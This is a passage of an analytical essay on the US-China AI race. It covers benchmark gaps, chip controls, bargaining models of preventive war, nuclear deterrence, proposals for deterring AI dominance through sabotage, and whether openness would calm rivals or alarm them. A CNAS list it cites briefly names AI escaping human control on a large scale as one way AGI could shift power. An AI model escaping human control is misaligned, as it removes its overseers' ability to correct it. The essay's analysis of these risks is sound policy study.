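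The argument that a first mover could keep its lead is that AI may improve itself, which machine tools could not do. Suppose one country's developers are four months ahead and AI then doubles the speed of their research, while their rivals continue at the old speed. After a year, the leaders have made two years of progress and their rivals have made one, so the lead has grown to 16 months. Segal warns that systems able to improve themselves quickly could widen the gap so much that middle powers never catch up.

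The main doubt about this case is whether the leader can keep its discoveries to itself. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could use its methods. Gilpin thought no leader could stop its techniques from spreading, and espionage would speed that spread. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer artificial general intelligence (AGI) if China develops it first. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

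Ding's argument fits the current evidence better, because adoption is slow and AI has had little effect on growth. It would be weaker if AI systems could do most of the work of adoption themselves. Firms took decades to learn to use electricity partly because they had to redesign factories and train people, but an AI system that can do a whole job requires less redesign and training.

### The gap between American and Chinese AI in late 2026

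The gap between Chinese and American AI models on general tests narrowed during 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in June, compared with 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put the lag at four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

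A gap in test scores varies with the task and is not the same as a gap in power. In July, British and American evaluators tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks. China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Cyberattack ability is closer to military power than most of what the general tests measure, so the 3 per cent gap on those tests probably understates the American advantage in a conflict.

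Chinese developers have done this with far fewer chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes their progress to efficiency. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, but analysts say this is not the only reason for the progress. The reason matters for the balance of power because a country that learns mainly from its rival's models can get close to them but will struggle to pass them.

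General progress in training methods helps a country that is short of chips, because it reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Earlier research found that this requirement fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a somewhat faster rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the fall at 16 to 60 times a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on a copy posted to the forum LessWrong objects that two or three inefficient models, including Grok 3, account for most of that result.

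These rates suggest how long a chip shortage should delay a follower. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's earlier results after about 18 months if the computing power needed for a given result fell threefold a year, seven months if it fell 16-fold, and five months if it fell 60-fold. This assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to training and that the follower learns new methods as soon as the leader does. On those assumptions, a four-month lag is surprisingly short. It suggests that Chinese developers are also more efficient, have had help from American models or have used chips outside China.

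Methods have become more important relative to the amount of computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Three earlier Claude models had nearly identical results after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but improvements in later stages led to scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability.

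If so, counting chips exaggerates the leader's advantage, and stolen methods could be worth more than a shipment of hardware. But researchers need chips to test new methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The United States is trying to widen the gap by cutting off that resource. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply much computing power to Chinese companies. American developers are also making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on tactics that Chinese firms have long relied on. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*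 (2026), Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

How much such a delay matters depends almost entirely on how fast AI makes economies grow. At 3 per cent growth, if the delay directly reduced national power, lengthening it from four months to nine would lower an otherwise equal challenger from 99 to 98 per cent of the leader's power, which no government would notice. At 30 per cent growth, the challenger would fall from 90 to 80 per cent, and at 100 per cent growth, from 72 to 47 per cent.

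### Turning AI into national power

The lag arithmetic holds only if a country four months ahead in AI is also four months ahead in power. CNAS argues that even a state that built AGI would not automatically dominate its rivals, because the system would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Converting AGI into power might sometimes not work.

CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power. It could raise economic growth, give a government more influence over information, provide new military capabilities, or escape human control on a large scale, and these changes could in turn have political effects. Loss of control and political unrest could leave the first country to build AGI weaker than before.

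*AI and International Security* (Laird, 2026), an OpenAI study published in February 2026, draws on interviews with former defence secretaries and national security advisers. It concludes that AI's largest effects on security would come from changes in the economic and institutional foundations of power rather than from autonomous weapons or cyber operations. This conclusion fits power transition theory, but it also implies that states would convert AI into power slowly, because institutions and industries take years to change.

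Political capacity also matters for AI, because a government can use only the computing power it has access to. Most American AI belongs to private companies. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its model in operations in Iran.

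A lead held by companies does not translate directly into a lead for their government. The Chinese Communist Party has a firmer hold on its country's technology companies than the American government has, and directs their work towards military uses. If the American government could have used only a fifth of its country's computing power in May 2025, and the Chinese government all of China's, the two would have had equal amounts. This is an extreme case, and in a long war the United States could probably compel its companies to help, as it turned car factories over to weapons production in the Second World War.

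### Three ways the balance could move

AI could enlarge the leading state's advantage, help a challenger catch up, or make the two change places repeatedly.

| Outcome | What would make it likely |
|---|---|
| The leader pulls away | AI speeds up its own development, and rivals can neither copy the methods nor get enough chips |
| The challenger catches up | New methods spread quickly, and the challenger puts AI to use more widely |
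| The order keeps reversing | Both countries make important discoveries, and each soon learns what the other knows |

A leader that pulls away strengthens the case for a unipolar peace only if its new lead is very large. Even in Benzell and colleagues' transformative case, China has 67 per cent of American output in 2100, far more than the quarter or third that many of Lind's great powers competed with. To end up with four times the power of a rival that started equal, a leader would have to stay 4.6 years ahead at 30 per cent annual growth, or about 17 months ahead at 100 per cent. Reported lags between American and Chinese AI models are much shorter.

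The challenger is more likely to catch up if AI acts like earlier general-purpose technologies. China would then gain ground by adopting AI faster than the United States. If both countries adopted it equally fast, the result would depend on China's older sources of growth. The evidence from late 2026 fits this outcome somewhat better than the first, because Chinese models have come close to American ones and AI has barely affected American growth. But the new chip controls are too recent to have had their full effect, and an ageing population may slow China's growth whatever happens in AI.

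The lead has already changed hands in some areas. ChinaTechNews reports that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents in 2026. National power could swing in the same way only if growth were very fast. If two equal countries took turns being three months ahead, the leader's advantage would be less than 1 per cent at 3 per cent growth. At 100 per cent growth, each country would go from 28 per cent ahead to 22 per cent behind and back again.

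Organski's theory was designed to explain a single overtaking over decades, not such reversals. If the two countries changed places every few months, neither would have time to write any international rules, and a dozen overtakings could fall within one of the twenty-year periods that researchers have used to test the theory. Armed forces would also change much more slowly than output, since a fleet takes decades of spending to build. A three-month lead would matter militarily only if it produced a working weapon before the other side caught up.

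## Whether an expected AI lead could itself cause a war

A government that believes a large lead keeps the peace has a reason to seek one through AI. But to gain such a lead over a near-equal rival, it would have to shift the balance of power within a few years, and in the bargaining models a fast shift is a cause of war. Even if a large lead is safe once a state has it, the years spent gaining it may be the most dangerous.

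The Soviet collapse brought unipolarity without a great-power war, but the Soviet Union kept its nuclear arsenal, so its leaders had little reason to fear invasion. Its decline also came from its own economy and politics, so its leaders could not have stopped it by attacking anything in the United States. A state losing an AI race might expect its rival to dictate terms to it before long, and it could attack the rival's data centres because it would know roughly where they were.

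### Two reasons to attack

The state that is ahead in AI may attack because it fears that its rival will catch up, or the state that is behind may attack because it fears that it never will. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, allows for both motives in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection.

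Gilpin's theory covers the leader's motive for war, since he lists preventive war among a declining leader's options. Organski built power transition theory around the challenger's choice. Kugler and Zagare's five stages depend on the present balance of power, so in their model a weak challenger has no reason to attack just because its position is about to get much worse.

In the bargaining model, the laggard does have a reason to fight before its rival's AI lead takes effect. Suppose it has a 0.4 chance of winning a war this year but only a 0.1 chance from next year, when the lead takes effect. The stake is again worth 1 a year, the discount factor is 0.9 and war costs the laggard *c*. Fighting now is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) − *c*, or 4 − *c*. If the laggard keeps the peace, its rival can offer it the whole stake this year. From next year, the rival will offer only as much as the laggard could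 gain by fighting then, which is 1 − *c* in total, or nothing if *c* is 1 or more.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | War |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The laggard therefore fights if the harm it would suffer from fighting is worth less than three years of the whole stake, even though it will probably lose. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

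A laggard is still easier to deter than a declining leader. The leader whose chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would fight unless war did it damage equal to at least seven years' worth of the stake. The laggard's chance would also fall by 0.3, but less damage would deter it because its chances in a war are already poor.

If both governments agree about who will win the race, only the expected loser has a reason to fight soon. But each could believe that the other is about to pull ahead, especially if their best systems are secret, and then both would want to fight soon.

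### What nuclear weapons do to this result

The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed three years' worth of almost any stake, so a laggard would not attack if it were certain that one would follow. In practice it would have to guess how likely escalation was. Suppose the losses from a conventional war equal one year's worth of the stake and those from a nuclear war equal 50 years' worth. The laggard then fights if it puts the risk of escalation below about 4 per cent. Governments have little evidence for estimating this risk, and an overconfident one could easily put it at 2 per cent.

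The model also measures the losses from war relative to the value of what is at stake. If a war would do as much harm as losing four years of influence over a disputed region, it might do only as much harm as losing two years of something twice as valuable, such as the regime's survival. A government that thinks AI threatens its survival is therefore harder to deter than one that thinks AI threatens its exports.

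Nuclear weapons may also keep the laggard's chances from falling so far. Fearon, whose 1995 article supplies the bargaining model, argues in the 2025 collection that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability on which deterrence rests. To do so, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that disarmed the other side or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps against submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse them. If missile defences improved greatly, states would look for other ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

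North Korea is Fearon's example of how little economic size matters against a nuclear state. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not made it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting risk. A country with much better AI could still lose such an auction to one that cared more about the outcome.

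If that is right, the laggard's chance of defending its vital interests might fall from 0.4 to only 0.35, and in the model it would keep the peace no matter how much or how little harm war would do. The argument is weaker for territory that neither side regards as vital. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But AI might also help the defenders, and he guesses that it would favour defence overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

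Mueller's chapter adds the qualification that governments act on what they expect AI to do. Chinese leaders who thought American AI would soon neutralise their nuclear forces would have a reason to act early, even if they were wrong. Fearon doubts that a government would plan a first strike merely because its prospects had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

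### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. Mazarr quotes their reasoning at length in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. If a rival builds and controls a superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at everything of strategic importance, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. They write that either way "states will act to disable threatening AI projects", by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to race for a monopoly.

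"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It also recommends keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous users, and keeping the United States competitive.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and assigns each a probability. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the laggard, though the roles could be reversed. Each probability in the table assumes the claims above it are true.

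| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a huge one | Nuclear deterrence may survive |
| China sets American AI back by at least six months | 60% | It cannot trust American promises about what happens afterwards | It fears escalation, or expects to catch up by copying |
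| The United States backs down | 60% | Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected sites |

Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 25 per cent that the threats work as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China acts and the United States does not back down. This second outcome is not much less likely than success, and it is the one most likely to lead to war, although the hostile acts might be limited to cyberattacks. The figures are one person's judgement, and the conclusion depends more on the reasons behind them than on the exact percentages.

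In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr's later essay repeats their main objections. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking. They also argued that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

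Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War reverses the logic of deterrence. Peace between the superpowers depended on each being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. The threat of sabotage works only if a state is ready to strike first, in response to a rival's progress in AI rather than an attack.

Delaney replies that thresholds can deter without being exact. NATO has no set rule about which Russian aircraft it will shoot down, but Russia still has to be careful. Delaney adds that a state could start with minor interference and escalate gradually, which would show its rival where the limits were. These replies make it more plausible that the threat would slow a race. They are weaker evidence that the threat would be safe, because a government that discovers its rival's limits by trial and error may cross one by accident.

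### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its society and its AI industry better able to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States aim to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than try to win it or slow it down.

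Promises are the weakest part of this approach because of the commitment problem. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough by themselves. Resilience does not depend on trust, because a country is less tempted to attack when an attack would achieve little.

But protection also threatens stability. If the leader's programme is safe from attack, the laggard can no longer count on being able to stop it, which was the reassurance that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped to provide. Mueller's chapter in the 2025 collection argues that a country cannot get the full benefit of both protection and vulnerability. He sorts the ways to prevent an attack into making it fail, making it harmful to the attacker and making peace more attractive, and expects any workable policy to combine them. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert attacks because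 the victim may not know whom to punish, so better methods of identifying attackers would help without threatening anyone.

### Game theory and games with people

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), RAND researcher Philip Root modelled the race between the United States and China as a series of games. He found that the two economies grow most if both states cooperate. But the basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each made the competition worse.

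The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition can make cooperation possible in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. That threat would be weaker in a race to AGI if one side could win so completely that the other could no longer punish it. Such a race would therefore be harder to restrain than an ordinary arms race.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's final model, which includes dangers that threaten both states and grow over time, such as the misuse of AI or AI that pursues harmful goals. For example, suppose each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both choose sabotage. If only one chooses sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is then the better choice for each state, whatever the other does. Now suppose each act of sabotage also increases a shared danger, which lowers both states' payoffs by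 2. If the rival cooperates, a state gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by choosing sabotage. If the rival chooses sabotage, it gets −2 by cooperating and −3 by choosing sabotage. Cooperation is now better in both cases.

In this example, the choice reverses once the shared danger's harm to each state exceeds 1. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends heavily on how much the two governments fear dangers that neither can escape by winning, and game theory cannot determine how strong that fear is.

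Games with human players give some idea of what people do when they have to decide quickly. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that are developing AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the game's developers as saying that governments in the game sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The developers have become more worried about this over time.

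Beliefs also influenced participants in RAND's exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants recommended more aggressive American responses if they thought reaching AGI first would give a country an advantage. Those responses would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. How much time participants thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI.

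These games show that the laggard's motive makes sense to real people, not only in a mathematical model. They are poor evidence of how often governments would act on it, because no one dies if a player orders an attack, and a game about a race encourages players to think that the race is what matters.

### What a government would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less attractive. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. The bargaining model can be used to test whether an attack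 requires all of these beliefs.

A government that goes to war over a rival's expected lead has to foresee that lead, but need not be sure of it. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 if its rival succeeds and stay at 0.4 if it fails, and war costs one year's worth of the stake. The laggard then fights if it thinks its rival has more than about a 26 per cent chance of success. If war costs two years' worth, the threshold is 44 per cent. The laggard can also be wrong about its rival, as Sparta may have been about Athens. Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for it, though he notes that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to exaggerate.

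Forecasts differ so much that governments could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. Mazarr finds that Chinese experts generally see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. If they are mistaken, China may not react until it is too late to prevent an American lead. That would make a preventive war less likely, but the two countries would learn their new relative power only in a crisis.

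The lead does not have to be decisive either, at least in the model. If war costs one year's worth of the stake, the laggard fights when its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.4 to anything below 0.32. That shift is far short of the total dominance that most writers on the subject discuss. But it has to happen within a year. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 spread over five years, at 0.06 a year, would not lead to war.

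Mazarr is optimistic mainly because he expects the change to be slow. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. Fearon likewise points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs production lines, training and many decisions that people disagree about. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that opponents in war make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. These obstacles make a sudden collapse in the laggard's chances less likely, though the case for gradual change would weaken if AI took over much of the work of invention and production.

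Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, disagrees about the likely result. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone will more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that other countries can no longer constrain it. No earlier treaty would then bind it, so its rivals may prefer to fight first even if they would happily accept a share of the wealth that superintelligence could produce. One reader replied that the chance of such an advantage was below 10 per cent because nuclear deterrence is so hard to overcome. They disagree about war mostly because they disagree about the technology, since both accept that a country would fear a rival it could not constrain.

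Even a temporary lead can cause a war if the laggard expects it to last long enough. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning will fall from 0.4 to 0.1 for two years and then recover, it receives nothing while it is behind, and fighting a war loses it one year's worth of the stake. Waiting is worth 3.19 and fighting now is worth 3, so it waits. If the lead will last three years, waiting is worth only 2.97, so it fights.

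However, the laggard can wait safely only if the leader does not use its advantage before losing it. A leader whose chance of winning was about to fall back from 0.9 to 0.6 would have its own reason for preventive war, and in the model it would fight unless war did it damage equal to at least eight years' worth of the stake. A short lead may therefore make the leader, rather than the laggard, the one more likely to start a war. The United States did not launch such an attack before its post-1945 nuclear monopoly ended, so leaders do not always follow this logic, but a laggard could not be sure that the next leader would show the same restraint.

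Whether force could stop the lead depends on what the attacker destroys and how quickly the victim can rebuild it. Delaney thinks computing power is centralised enough to be vulnerable, while Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. If an attack only delays the lead, the laggard gains much less than it would by winning a war. In the model's settlement, the laggard gets 30 per cent of the stake each year before the shift and nothing afterwards, assuming a war cost of one year's stake. An even chance of delaying the shift by a year is therefore worth 15 per cent of a year's stake. A 5 per cent risk of provoking a war that cost three years' stake would cancel that gain.

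A laggard may also be able to limit the lead without attacking. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the expensive early research, obtain their results through espionage and put them to use faster. An attack on those companies would then damage the source of China's own progress. Russia has less hope of catching up, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to interfere.

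But AI could cause a war without being its target. A government that expected to lose its chance of taking or keeping Taiwan could fight for Taiwan now without attacking any data centres. In the model, this would be rational even if nobody could stop the rival's progress, as long as the winner could keep what it took. Better protection for AI companies would not help prevent such a war.

An expected lead can therefore cause a war even if it is not certain, total or permanent, and even if it cannot be stopped. The model does require that the laggard's chances fall steeply and that the laggard thinks it can bear the losses of a war. The lag of a few months between American and Chinese models in late 2026 gives little reason to expect such a fall soon. That would change if growth were fast enough to turn those months into a large gap in military power.

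### Would openness calm rivals or alarm them?

In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace holds when rivals can see whether a state is arming, which suggests that openness should help prevent war. Rivals can see only part of a country's AI capability, though. Satellites can show roughly how much data-centre capacity it has, as Delaney notes, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable its unreleased models are.

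In the 2025 collection, Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' abilities is more dangerous than the abilities themselves, so fast development that everyone can observe may be safer than slow development in secret. Rivals would see published test results and signs of how much computing power developers use, but not the designs of the systems. AGI might also help governments predict how their rivals would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety to get ahead.

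Debs and Monteiro's result is hard to apply to AI because states develop AI largely for economic reasons. A government that would abandon a secret weapon once its rivals could see it might well refuse to abandon a technology its industries depended on. If it refused, openness would let the lagging state see how little time it had left.

The effect of openness depends on what the laggard already suspected. If the laggard attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a decisive American lead is above 26 per cent, an estimate of 40 per cent leads it to attack. If openness revealed the truth and that estimate was right on average, it would attack in only 40 per cent of cases. With an estimate of 20 per cent, it would stay at peace without openness but attack in 20 per cent of cases with it. Openness therefore makes war less likely if the laggard was already suspicious enough to attack, and more likely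 if it was not. If Mazarr is right about Chinese experts, China is currently closer to the second position.

This example leaves out what governments could do with the information besides attack, such as slow down, share the results or negotiate limits before the lead became large. Openness about the leader's methods would also help the laggard catch up. That would remove the laggard's reason to attack, but also much of the leader's reward for being ahead, so the leader will probably offer to reveal less than the laggard wants to see.

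Inspection would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often the same system. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see commercial secrets and military weaknesses, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for a few distinctive kinds of facility. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisably different, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would help rivals count military systems, but they still would not know how soon a civilian system might become good enough to design better weapons.

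Information can also fail to reassure because the other side misreads it. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that Swaine helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Regular contact might reduce such mistakes. AI was one of the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

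Openness would help most if it let a rival check the leader's intentions as well as its abilities. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a replacement without that safeguard. If this worked, it would address the commitment problem directly, because the commitment not to overthrow governments would still hold after the United States became too strong for anyone else to enforce it. China would have to be able to verify the training, and the United States would have to give up some of the freedom of action that made the lead worth having.
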